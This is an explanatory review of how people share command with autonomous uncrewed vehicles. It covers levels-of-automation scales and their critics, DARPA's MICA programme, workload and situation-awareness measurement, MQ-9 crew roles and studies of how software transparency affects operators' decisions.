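# How People Share Command of Autonomous Vehicles, and the Technology Gaps That Remain

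## What does it mean to share command with autonomous vehicles?

In mixed-initiative command, people and software both propose actions, make decisions and carry them out during a mission with uncrewed vehicles. These are aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with no one aboard, but they still need people to operate them. The Predator, for example, the US Air Force's best-known uncrewed aircraft of the 2000s, flew with a pilot and a sensor operator at a ground station, so a larger fleet meant more crews. Engineers have tried to reduce the number of people needed per vehicle by giving the vehicles more autonomy, meaning the ability to choose among courses of action, within set limits, without step-by-step instruction. Someone still has to set the limits, notice when the vehicle's choices no longer suit the mission, and step in. Most research on how to divide the work between people and software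 comes from military aviation, though rescue services and drone-delivery firms face much the same problem.

### One flood search, four arrangements

Suppose a river floods a valley overnight and leaves people on roofs and high ground. The rescue service sends one helicopter, with a pilot and a sensor operator who works its thermal camera. A mission commander at the emergency centre decides which areas matter most. The service also has four small uncrewed aircraft with cameras. How the service shares command determines how many people those four aircraft need and what those people do.

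In remote piloting, a pilot on the ground flies each aircraft with a stick and live video. Software may steady the aircraft against the wind, but the pilot makes every turn. Four aircraft need four pilots, and if the radio link breaks, no one is flying the aircraft.

Under supervisory control, a person enters a route for each aircraft, the autopilot flies it, and the person watches and intervenes when something goes wrong. Thomas Sheridan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1970s for machines that can decide and act for short periods under restricted conditions. The person plans, gives the machine orders, monitors it from a distance, and occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls.

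With delegation, the mission commander hands over a goal and some limits: search the east bank from the bridge to the mill, stay below the helicopter's altitude, and report anyone found. The planner, the software that generates or checks the mission plan, divides the bank among the aircraft and picks the routes. The commander sees waypoints only if she asks for them.

Under mixed initiative, either the person or the software can start an exchange, whereas under delegation only the person does. For example, one aircraft's camera picks up warm shapes on a roof outside its area, and the planner proposes a diversion unprompted. The commander can accept, change or refuse it. The sensor operator, unsure about the shapes, takes over that aircraft's camera for a minute and then gives it back. When the helicopter turns towards the roof, the software immediately moves the nearest uncrewed aircraft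 out of its way and reports the move afterwards.

Real systems mix these arrangements, often within a single minute of flight, which is a large part of the problem with the best-known attempt to rank them.

### The ten-level scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed adding modest computer help to remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, while leaving higher-level planning to people. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, but the vehicles that might replace them were clumsy, and fully autonomous robots did not exist. One of the MIT group's systems let an operator teach an arm to unscrew a nut. The operator recorded the grip and the half-turn, then added a test that made the arm pull on the nut and turn again if it met resistance. The arm ran the sequence alone and returned control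 once the nut came free.

Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of how much of a decision the computer takes over. Later authors reworded it slightly. Here is the common later version, applied to deciding where an aircraft in the flood search should look next.

| Level | Who decides where the aircraft looks next |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides without help. |
| 2 | The planner lists all the options. |
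| 3 | The planner narrows the list to a few. |
| 4 | The planner recommends one area. |
| 5 | The planner recommends one and sends the aircraft if the person approves. |
| 6 | The planner sends the aircraft unless the person vetoes the choice within a set time. |
| 7 | The planner sends the aircraft and always informs the person afterwards. |
| 8 | The planner sends the aircraft and informs the person only on request. |
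| 9 | The planner sends the aircraft and informs the person only if its own rules call for it. |
| 10 | The planner decides and acts without regard to the person. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because it changes what happens when the commander is distracted. At level 5 the search is delayed, while at level 6 the vehicle treats her lack of response as approval.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised the scheme by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level of automation for each stage instead of a single overall level. In the flood search, software might point the cameras almost unaided, share the work of spotting people in the images,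 only recommend which roof to visit first, and fly the aircraft entirely by itself. They wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that the choice needs care because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a commander who no longer draws search routes must instead judge the routes that software draws.

### Why critics distrust a single scale

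The ten levels spread far beyond undersea work, and in 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken them more seriously than he expected. The US military used them to plan which machines to build.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) criticizes that habit bluntly. The board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, had a task force review many of the studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had funded. The task force judged them unhelpful to designers and even counter-productive. It mainly objected that a scale of machine capability draws attention to the computer and away from the joint work of computer and operator. A scale also implies that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, but several functions run at once, each with its own division of labour, so one aircraft can be at several levels at the same time.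 During the rooftop diversion above, the flying is at level 7 or higher, the choice of roof at level 5, and the camera at level 1 for as long as the sensor operator controls it.

According to the Defense Science Board, the damage came from treating Sheridan's levels as a development plan, with level 4 this year and level 6 in five years. Sheridan had meant them to describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time. Programmes that treated them as a plan built impressive separate functions but neglected the connections between them, and the services then needed extra staff to fill the gaps. Treating the levels this way also suggested that people would no longer be involved at the highest one. The task force replied that "there exist no fully autonomous systems", just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

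The task force proposed that designers replace levels with three questions about a system: who does each mental task at each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander; how that allocation shifts between phases of the mission; and what problems each piece of autonomy creates elsewhere. For instance, a planner tuned to be optimal in expected conditions tends to be brittle in unexpected ones, and a plan that software computes quickly may be hard to revise when it proves wrong.

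Matthew Johnson, a roboticist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and his colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that a designer needs to know what each party requires from the other while performing a function, whereas levels specify only who performs it. An aircraft may fly its search leg by itself, but the helicopter pilot still has to know where it will turn, and the aircraft still depends on the sensor operator to confirm that a warm shape is a person and not a cow. No level on the scale describes either need. Johnson's group built its method, coactive design, around such dependencies.

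A single scale also assumes that the person loses whatever control the machine gains, which is often false. An aircraft that hovers in place on its own gives the sensor operator more control over what she sees, because she no longer has to correct for drift.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument on design. The levels survive because they are convenient. People who write contracts or regulations want a number, and the board's framework gives them a list of questions. Carmakers still use a scale of this kind. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to how such research should catch up with automated vehicles. Its opening paper, by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, went back to Sheridan and Verplank's work, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. The scale still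 works well enough for describing one decision at one moment, and "level 5" and "level 6" remain useful shorthand for asking permission and allowing a veto.

### Mixed initiative, from desktop software to DARPA

The phrase "mixed initiative" came to vehicles from research on dialogue and software assistants. In the late 1990s, designers of computer interfaces publicly debated whether to build intelligent agents that would sense what users were doing and act for them, or better tools for people to inspect and manipulate things directly. In his essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued for combining the two.

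That essay is one of three in *Mixed-initiative interaction* (Allen, Guinn and Horvitz, 1999). Marti Hearst's introduction to the set defines mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time, and most later work echoes this definition. Her example was AIDE, a program that helps a person explore a data set by making suggestions and responding to the person's guidance about what to do next. James Allen's essay in the set graded how much initiative a system may take. At the lowest level, it may volunteer a report. At higher levels, it may open a side conversation to clear something up, or run a fixed part of the task. At the highest level, the parties negotiate who should lead on what.

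Timing makes sharing command hard. A planner may make a good suggestion at the wrong moment, such as proposing a diversion while the commander is talking the helicopter down through power lines. Horvitz (2007), in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described the difficulty in terms of joint activity, in which people must reach a common understanding of the goal, the setting, and what each will contribute and when. Software starts with almost none of this understanding.

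Sharing the choice of how much autonomy to use seems to help in some cases. Hardin and Goodrich's *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* describes an experiment in managing large robot teams, in which a supervisor and a group of searchers jointly decided how much autonomy the situation called for. Overall performance was better than when an agent had exclusive control of its own level of autonomy. They also note that earlier work found that the benefits depend on workload and on the operator's expertise.

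The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, tried to extend the idea to whole fleets. *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-teams (MICA)* (2001) invited proposals for a four-year programme with a budget of about $65 million. The software was meant to help a commander choose the make-up of each team, assign tasks and plan paths that avoided collisions and enemy defences, all against an intelligent adversary and with unreliable information. One of the five research topics was "variable initiative interaction", in which operators and vehicles pass decision authority back and forth. Test problems would start with two to five teams of five to ten vehicles and grow to as many as ten teams of 20 to 30. DARPA also aimed for a ratio of one operator to five vehicles by 2003 and one to 30 by 2005.

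The programme fell far short of its goal. DARPA's priorities changed, and it ended the funding in September 2003, seven months before the first milestone. *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams, Open Experimentation Platform* (Corman, Herm and colleagues, 2004) describes the tests run by Boeing, which built the programme's simulator. Boeing tested two unfinished control systems, neither of which let the operator edit a plan. In the one built by Draper, the operator could adjust a table of target values beforehand and then accept or reject the whole plan. To make the system leave certain targets alone outside a given zone, the operator had to work out which values to set to zero. The Draper system also replanned after even trivial changes in its data, so aircraft received new assignments or went home before they had finished anything.

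Each system lost roughly 12 to 18 aircraft for every enemy asset it destroyed. Boeing's much simpler controller, which reacted within seconds to warnings that enemy radar had detected an aircraft, lost five aircraft for every three assets destroyed. The comparison deserves some caution because Boeing designed and ran the test and wrote the simple controller, and Corman and colleagues say the research teams needed more time. The finding about plan editing does not depend on these scores. When the mixed-initiative programme ended, its planners took nearly all the initiative in planning, and operators could only approve or reject the plans.

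In *Mixed-Initiative Control of Robotic Systems*, Freeman and MacMillan (2002) listed seven things a person must do with such a system: configure it, give it data, review its recommendations, monitor the mission, monitor the software itself, take direct control when necessary, and balance all this against other duties. They thought nobody could hold a complete mental model of software that complex, so an operator needs a rough sense of which situations the system handles well, and detailed knowledge only of those.

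### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Boeing planned to test whether people could safely control teams of five to 30 vehicles, but the programme ended before it could do so. Any such test has to measure the person's state as well as the mission's outcome.

Workload is the mental effort that a set of tasks demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which a person rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. The person then picks which item mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. An item's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. If time pressure is rated 80 and is picked in all five of its pairs, it adds 80 × 5 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the score.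 Many experimenters skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

Ratings come after the event and depend on memory and honesty, so experimenters often add a minor second task, such as answering radio calls. They treat slower answers as a sign that the main task is using up the person's capacity. Other experimenters record heart rate, pupil size or brain activity. These signals can be measured continuously, but heat, light and nervousness also affect them.

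Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as the US Air Force's chief scientist, defined these three parts. To measure situation awareness, she freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as which aircraft has the least battery left, which roofs nobody has checked and where the helicopter will be in two minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Researchers can't pause a real flood, so in the field they ask questions over the radio while the displays stay on, and time the replies. Some instead ask people to rate their own awareness, but these ratings can't account for what people don't know they have missed, such as a stranded family.

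Low workload does not guarantee good awareness, so an experiment that reports only one of them can mislead. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating jobs with a great deal of responsibility and "very little to do". Someone who has watched four aircraft fly themselves for 40 minutes may report hardly any workload and still be unable to say which streets the aircraft have covered.

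## Which tasks belong to pilots, sensor operators and mission commanders?

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force began by sorting the work of a mission into three ranks, or "echelons". It wanted designers to decide who does each mental task at each rank.

### The Board's three ranks

The pilot and the sensor operator make up the lowest rank. They handle a single vehicle, moving it, operating its sensors and any weapons, maintaining communications and watching for faults. In the flood search, they fly one aircraft along the river, keep the camera on the roofs and notice if a motor is running hot.

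The section leader or team lead, who ranks above them, plans the mission, replans it when something changes, and coordinates the vehicles. The leader also tries to spot failures before they disrupt the plan. In the flood search, the leader has to divide the east bank among the four aircraft, then divide it again when one runs low on battery.

The Board gave the mission commander scenario assessment, scenario planning and contingency management. Scenario assessment here covers what is happening across the whole valley, what it means for the rescue and what may happen next. Scenario planning sets the aims of the operation and the resources for each, whereas mission planning decides which vehicle does what. For example, the commander might send two aircraft to a campsite and leave the farms to the helicopter. The team lead would then work out the search areas at the campsite. Contingency management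 means preparing for events that would wreck the plan, such as a dam failing upstream, and choosing a response if one happens.

Murphy and Shields (2012), the task force's co-chairs, presented the same scheme in their slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. They put an executive officer, intelligence analysts and support staff alongside the mission commander, so the top rank is a small office rather than one person. They also listed situation awareness among the functions, though it differs by rank. A pilot needs to know about the aircraft and the air around it, while the Board described the commander's situation awareness as less about vehicles and more about understanding a complex and sometimes fast-changing battle.

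These ranks describe kinds of work, and one person can do work from several of them. The flood service has no team lead, so the mission commander divides up the river bank herself unless the planner does it. Murphy and Shields stressed that some mix of people and computers performs every function, and that moving a function from a person to a computer changes the system's performance, cost and staffing. They also thought that as vehicles and software gain autonomy, the critical problems shift to coordination between roles and ranks.

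In 2012 most of the autonomy was in low-level tasks. Software turned a list of waypoints into control movements, kept sensors pointed at targets and converted raw sensor data into target tracks. The services used even this software unevenly. Soldiers often needed two people for one small uncrewed aircraft, one to fly it and one to watch the raw video, although the Board thought existing software would let one person run several of them part-time. At the highest level, staff often worked out largely by hand how to assign dozens of aircraft, each with several possible loads of sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. The Board considered this an excellent job for planning software.

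The scheme is the judgement of a panel that included two retired Air Force generals and a retired admiral. It shows which role each kind of work belongs to, but it doesn't measure how much of that work people were doing.

### An interview study of 27 operators

Maia Cook and Harvey Smallman, of the Pacific Science & Engineering Group in San Diego, interviewed 27 expert operators over four months in 2012 for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (2013). The US Navy's research office paid for the work. The Pentagon expected one person to eventually supervise several vehicles on several missions, and the researchers wanted to know what that person's displays and software should do.

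Four groups contributed in sequence, each building on the work of earlier groups. An expert on uncrewed boats with experience of Navy exercises corrected a draft list of tasks, and then five people from a military test site corrected it further. Thirteen people from a leading commercial supplier of uncrewed aircraft sorted the tasks by how much of each one software did, or should do. Finally, eight trainers from a large Air Force school reviewed the information a supervisor would need from software that detects problems.

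Twenty-two of the 27 had worked as pilots (the study calls them vehicle operators), 19 as sensor operators and 11 as mission commanders. Those who had held any of these roles had held two on average. Their experience ranged from one to 14 years, on craft as different as the small ScanEagle and the armed Reaper.

The list of tasks took the form of a matrix, with roles as rows and steps as columns. Cook and Smallman first made it out of sticky notes on butcher paper, so that the experts would feel free to rearrange it. The four steps are monitor, detect, assess and decide, which roughly follow the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed for automation. In simplified form, the matrix looks like this:

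| Role | Monitor | Detect | Assess | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The vehicle and its surroundings | A fault, an obstacle or bad weather | Whether a fix is possible, and at what risk | Carry on, steer differently or return to base |
| Sensor operator | The camera or other sensor | A malfunction or poor images | How bad the images are, and whether a fix is possible | Carry on or use another sensor |
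| Mission commander | The team, the airspace and the customer | Events that may harm the team's work or the mission | How important the mission is, and whether it can change | Carry on, replace an operator or redirect the team |

The customer here is whoever needs the information, such as the boat crews waiting for the location of a stranded family. The tasks concern catching problems rather than watching in general, because operators told the interviewers they worked this way. A sensor operator makes sure the picture stays good enough and acts when it is getting worse, rather than trying to get the best possible picture at every moment.

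For the sorting, the researchers needed a scale that operators could learn in minutes. They reduced the older scales to five categories and explained them with supermarket self-checkouts before moving on to aircraft. This is how the categories apply to spotting a problem with a vehicle's health, such as a bad oil reading:

| Category | Who decides that a reading is a problem |
|---|---|
| Fully human | The person watches the readings and has to find every problem. |
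| Human delegated | The software flags every out-of-range reading, and the person decides which ones matter. |
| Human supervised | The software flags a selection, and the person approves or dismisses each one. |
| Nearly autonomous | The software decides which ones matter, and the person has a limited time to dismiss them. |
| Fully autonomous | The software decides, and the person cannot review or dismiss anything. |

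"Human delegated" is a confusing name, since the person keeps nearly all the judgement. In moving from "human supervised" to "nearly autonomous", the system stops needing a person's permission to act, but the person can still veto the action. Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale differ in the same way.

The 13 experts highlighted printouts of the matrix, using one colour per category. They did this once for current practice and once for an ideal arrangement about 20 years ahead, in which one person would manage several vehicles on several missions with much better automation.

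The experts classed the vast majority of tasks in current practice as fully human, including all of the mission commander's. Pilots and sensor operators had some help, mainly from software that sorted readings into alert categories. A few sensor functions, such as steadying the camera, ran by themselves.

Their future matrix used all five categories. They wanted software to do much more of the detecting and assessing for pilots and sensor operators, but whether it should ask permission, allow a veto or act alone varied by task. They kept people more involved in deciding what to do, in many of the mission commander's tasks, and in any event with serious consequences. They thought, for example, that a person was needed to notice when something was about to disappoint the customer.

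### How far to trust the sorting

The 13 experts' description of 2012 deserves more trust than their view of the future, because they knew the tools they were describing and other evidence supports them. The Defense Science Board, which finished gathering its information in October 2011, had also found that the services were leaving proven automation unused. Cook and Smallman found operators writing a gauge's starting value on their screens with dry-erase markers so that they could see it drift, which suggests that the software did not track the change for them. Still, the experts were rating uncrewed aircraft in general, and automation varied from one model to another.

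The future matrix records what people wanted from technology that did not yet exist. Cook and Smallman acknowledge that current operators cannot foresee future missions or vehicles and have little experience of relying on automation. The study involved no flying, so it can't show whether the preferred arrangement would work better than another.

The instructions probably shaped the answers as well. The interviewers told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical, and that automation should assist people and not replace them. They also gave the experts criteria for sorting the tasks: whether a task needs long experience, whether its rules depend on context, whether it involves handling a lot of data at once, and whether failure could kill someone. These criteria already favour giving detection to software and the commander's work to people. The examples of future automation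 that the experts heard, such as collision avoidance and target tracking, also mostly concerned vehicles and sensors. So the finding that operators want people to keep most command tasks is weaker than it first appears.

All 13 sorters came from one company. The Navy and Air Force participants worked only on the list of tasks and the information needs. The sorters discussed their choices as a group, and Cook and Smallman present the result as a coloured chart, with no measure of how far the experts agreed. The study also ran in a single year, when operators had seen little automation that they might have wanted to extend to the commander.

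Cook and Smallman left out planning, takeoff and landing to concentrate on monitoring during a mission, which they considered the hardest part of supervisory control. Their matrix also has no row for a team lead. The experts' caution about automating command therefore doesn't contradict the Board's enthusiasm for planning software. The Board wanted help assigning dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets, mostly before takeoff. The experts were thinking about judgements during a mission, such as whether a tired operator needs replacing. An organisation could reasonably automate much of the assignment work and leave those judgements to a person.

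### Who does what in an MQ-9 crew

According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the basic crew of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, is a pilot and an enlisted crew member. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and the enlisted crew member operates the sensors and weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when required. Under the main operating concept in the fact sheet, the crew works from the continental United States. Traditionally, a separate crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, and the main crew flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

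The pilot's duties go beyond those of the Board's lowest rank. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the pilot in command is ultimately responsible for mission planning, which the Board assigned to the team lead. Operations and intelligence staff share the work, and a different crew may draw up the plan. Before taking command, the pilot must still make sure that everyone has been briefed, and must also make sure that the whole crew acknowledges any change made in flight.

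Command also passes from one pilot to another during a mission, because pilots take turns in the ground station. Each incoming pilot gets a briefing on the mission and the aircraft's condition, and makes the final decision on whether it is safe to change over. The crew replaces one person at a time so that somebody is always watching the aircraft.

Besides pointing the camera, the sensor operator must immediately warn the pilot about nearby aircraft, worsening weather, high ground or a departure from the assigned airspace. During a landing, the sensor operator monitors the approach. If it goes outside set limits, he or she calls for the pilot to abandon it, then checks that the pilot's controls are set for a climb. In Cook and Smallman's matrix, the pilot watches for obstacles and weather, but in a real crew both people do, as a check on each other.

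The division of work changes with the phase of flight. When the aircraft is above 2,000 feet and not in a critical phase, one qualified pilot may operate it with the sensor operator's seat empty. In critical phases, a sensor operator must occupy that seat unless the unit commander has authorised a particular pilot to do so. Whenever the crew uses a weapon or the laser, a sensor operator, who may be a trainee, must work the laser.

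Operations can require many more people than the two-person crew. In 2012 the Defense Science Board noted that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol. A crew can sometimes control more than one aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *small uncrewed aircraft systems* page reports that one pilot and one sensor operator from an Air Force special operations wing controlled three Reapers.

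Software has taken over some of the flying. The 2023 procedures added rules for automatic takeoff and landing, which the Board had listed among the proven but underused capabilities. The main crew can now launch and land the aircraft by satellite, which used to require the crew near the runway. The Air Force was introducing the change gradually and using both methods in the meantime. The sensor operator still has to watch an automatic approach and call out the same deviations as in a manual one.

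The aircraft carries an "emergency mission", a stored route that it flies by itself if it loses its link to the crew. On the way back to base from beyond direct radio range, the pilot must delete waypoints from this route as the aircraft passes them. Otherwise, an aircraft that lost its link near home could turn back towards a point it had already passed. At least once an hour, the crew checks the emergency mission along with fuel, oil, electrical power, engine readings and the data link.

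### Has software taken over the commander's tasks?

The division of tasks depends partly on what "mission commander" means. The Board used the term for a senior officer with a staff, who assesses the whole situation and allocates forces. Cook and Smallman used it for the person who oversees a vehicle's pilot and sensor operator and looks after the customer. In an MQ-9 crew, the pilot appears to have taken over much of that oversight, sometimes with a mission coordinator's help.

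In the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Training* (2023), a mission commander is a pilot with a special certificate who plans, coordinates, briefs, leads and debriefs operations that combine several kinds of forces. Squadron commanders choose candidates from pilots who already hold a flight lead's certificate, which depends on judgement, personal qualities and technical knowledge. A candidate must follow at least one such mission from planning to debriefing, then lead at least one under an instructor who holds the mission commander's certificate. Ground training covers airspace restrictions, air refuelling, enemy air defences and coordination between units.

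All of these duties belong to a person. The mission commander may hand over part of the mission, but only to a deputy or to the commander of one part of the force. The manual's section on mission commanders doesn't mention planning software.

That silence proves little about the tools commanders use, because the manual sets training standards and the Air Force keeps its detailed MQ-9 tactics in separate volumes, one of them secret. Planning software might draft routes or check a plan for conflicts without appearing in the rules on who may hold a certificate. As of January 2023, people were still responsible for the plan, but it is unclear how much of the planning was done by software. It is impossible to tell from the published manuals whether the "fully human" label from 2012 still fits. Repeating the sorting exercise with serving mission commanders from more than one organisation would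 give a better answer.

A person can be responsible for work that someone or something else did. Murphy and Shields listed "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of uncrewed systems. An MQ-9 pilot is already responsible for plans that other people may have drawn up, and can question those people at the briefing. If an automated planner produced the route, the pilot would be just as responsible for it, but would need another way to find out why it avoided one valley and crossed another.

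## How do people and software assess a situation together?

People and software usually share scenario assessment. When a planner routes an aircraft around one valley and across another, the reason is usually its data about the two valleys, so a pilot who wants to check the route has to check the assessment behind it.

### From a warm shape to a decision

In the flood search, software first scans the thermal video and marks warm shapes that could be people. Most roofs are empty, so even a good detector can produce more false alarms than finds. Suppose the valley has 1,000 roofs with people on ten of them, and the detector flags nine in ten occupied roofs and one in 50 empty ones. It will flag nine occupied roofs and about 20 empty ones. The detector classifies about 98% of the roofs correctly, yet fewer than a third of its flags mark roofs with people on them. A sensor operator who sees only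 the flags may conclude that the software is useless and ignore later flags.

Fusion combines several reports about the same place. Suppose a second detector, working on ordinary video, has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. Both detectors will then flag the same eight or so of the ten occupied roofs and, on average, fewer than one empty roof. The commander can rely on a flag from both detectors, but if she waits for both she will miss about two occupied roofs. The gain is smaller in practice because mistakes are rarely independent. A large dog can fool both cameras, and two phone calls may repeat one neighbour's guess.

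People need to know what went into a report that combines several sources. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the example of a robot that locates emergency zones from satellite images and ground sensors. If the ground sensors become unreliable, an operator who knows about both sources can take over, but one who sees only the finished map has no reason to doubt it.

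The next step is to decide what the combined report means. Warm shapes on a roof may be a stranded family, or a rescue crew that has already reached them. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, suggests that software can detect an object and leave a person to judge its significance. The commander may have heard over the radio that a boat is at the house, which no camera shows.

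Projection means predicting how the situation will change. Software can calculate how soon the water will reach the roof and whether an aircraft has enough battery to wait there, as long as its measurements are right. But the commander may know that engineers upstream are about to open a dam.

A person has to confirm or overrule the assessment at some point, and when they should do so depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much time is left. Sending a small aircraft for a closer look uses a few minutes of battery, so the software can do it without permission. Sending the helicopter takes it away from other people who need it, so the commander should confirm that decision. In very fast situations, authority can pass from the operator to the software partway through. In missile defence, according to Barnes and colleagues, an operator can override the automatic response until a critical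 time limit, after which the system acts by itself. The operator can make little use of that override if finding out what an alert means takes up the available time.

### One altitude alert with two causes

Cook and Smallman, whose interviews with operators produced the matrix of roles and tasks, describe an alert with this fault, which warns an MQ-9 pilot that the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. The aircraft may be in "speed preference mode", in which it temporarily disregards altitude. It will then return to the right height unaided, and the pilot need only monitor it. Alternatively, the crew may be keeping the speed lever in the ground station less than fully forward to save fuel. In that case the aircraft will not correct itself, and the pilot has to act.

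The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to look up several other pieces of information on separate displays to tell them apart. The system already has the information needed to interpret such alerts but does not combine it with the warning. A better alert would show the cause and whether the aircraft will recover by itself, which would not require a new sensor.

Cook and Smallman found the same weaknesses in other alerts. Most covered a limited set of readings about the vehicle and its sensors, were not ranked by priority and did not account for context. Operators had to work out the cause, the urgency and the likely outcome themselves. "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds," one of them said. Pilots also learn to wait when an alert often clears by itself, which is the wrong response when the lever is the cause.

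This kind of monitoring is reactive, because the operator waits for an alert before diagnosing and dealing with the problem. Proactive monitoring means looking for readings that are drifting away from normal while there is still time to act. Suppose a motor on one of the flood-search aircraft is heating up by two degrees a minute and the alarm sounds at 90 degrees. An operator who notices the trend at 70 degrees has ten minutes to bring the aircraft home before the alarm sounds, while one who relies on the alarm may get it when the aircraft is over deep water.

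The MQ-9 crew's hourly check is proactive, and the interviewed operators generally tried to work this way. Their displays made this difficult because they showed current values in many crowded windows and little about how those values had changed. The operators' dry-erase notes substituted for a trend line, and nuclear power plant operators have invented very similar workarounds.

Adding vehicles makes the problem worse because each one's faults generate more alerts. Better detection software could also increase the load if it finds more anomalies than a person can review. The Air Force trainers whom Cook and Smallman interviewed consistently wanted to see a problem's type and severity immediately, but were willing to look up details such as how long it would last. This seems sensible, since a supervisor can use type and severity to decide whether to drop what she is doing. Like the operators'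 future matrix, though, the trainers' preference is only a forecast.

### Showing what the software is doing, why, and what it expects

The altitude alert gives the pilot a fact without a reason or a forecast. It lacks what researchers call transparency, the degree to which software shows what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A related term, observability, refers to whether a person can see the software's state and how it is changing. The word "transparent" can mislead, because engineers also use it for a remote-control system that the operator stops noticing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls that meaning "seeing-through" and the one used here "seeing-into".

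In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the most widely used model of transparency. It uses Endsley's three parts of situation awareness to set out what a display must show a person about the software itself.

| Level | What the display shows | Example from the flood search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's goal, current state and proposed action | Aircraft 2 will go to the mill roof. |
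| 2 | The reasons, constraints and trade-offs behind the action | Aircraft 2 is the nearest one with enough battery. |
| 3 | The expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty | It should arrive in four minutes, but the wind may delay it. |

These levels describe how much a person can see. They are separate from Sheridan and Verplank's levels, since software at any level of automation could show all of this or none of it. Chen's group suggested that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this suggestion.

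### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) was an early and influential test of the model. Participants used a computer to direct a group of uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, the software offered two plans and recommended one. Participants could accept the recommendation or choose the other plan.

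Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the display showed only the basic plan. The middle level added reasons for the plan, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they could cover the area, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor. The highest level added sources of uncertainty, such as fog that might affect a vehicle's speed.

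The software's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Participants had to notice when something they knew should override the software, and Bhaskara reports how often they got this right. The table's figures for the lowest level come from subtracting the reported gains. The last column combines the other two, given that the preferred plan was right in five of every eight missions.

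| What the display showed | Accepted the preferred plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

Someone who accepted every preferred plan without reading it would have been right 62.5% of the time, and participants did only slightly better when they saw the plan alone. Seeing the reasons as well helped them both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding the uncertainty barely changed how often they accepted good plans, but it cut the share of bad plans they accepted from 33% to 19%.

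The participants did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload as the display showed more, although earlier research had suggested they would. They trusted the software's suggestions more with the fullest display than when it showed only the plan.

These results depend on the software always displaying accurate supporting information, even when its preference was wrong. Real systems can't guarantee that. A faulty sensor would produce a bad plan and bad reasons for it. The same caution applies to a language model that describes a scene or explains a choice, because its explanation may be fluent but false. A person checking such an explanation needs access to the image or report it came from.

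### Is it worth showing uncertainty?

Mercado's experiment could not show whether forecasts or uncertainty information helped, because its fullest display combined them. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up. Barnes and colleagues report that decisions again improved when the display showed uncertainty, most clearly when the right choice was to reject the software's preferred option. Trust ratings did not improve significantly. Bhaskara is more cautious about the follow-up because it was published without the statistics needed to judge whether its differences were significant.

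People may also dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface, built on Chen's model, for managing uncrewed vehicles. When the display showed uncertainty, performance rose but usability appeared to fall. Choosing displays by operator preference could therefore easily lead a team to pick the one that produces worse performance.

Results from other experiments are less favourable. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions in which they chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles with advice from software. They used the advice more accurately in the 100 missions with high transparency than in the 100 with low transparency. About half of them also saw how confident the software was, but this did not help. This may be because a bare statement of confidence gave them nothing to compare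 with incoming reports, whereas Mercado's display named what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog.

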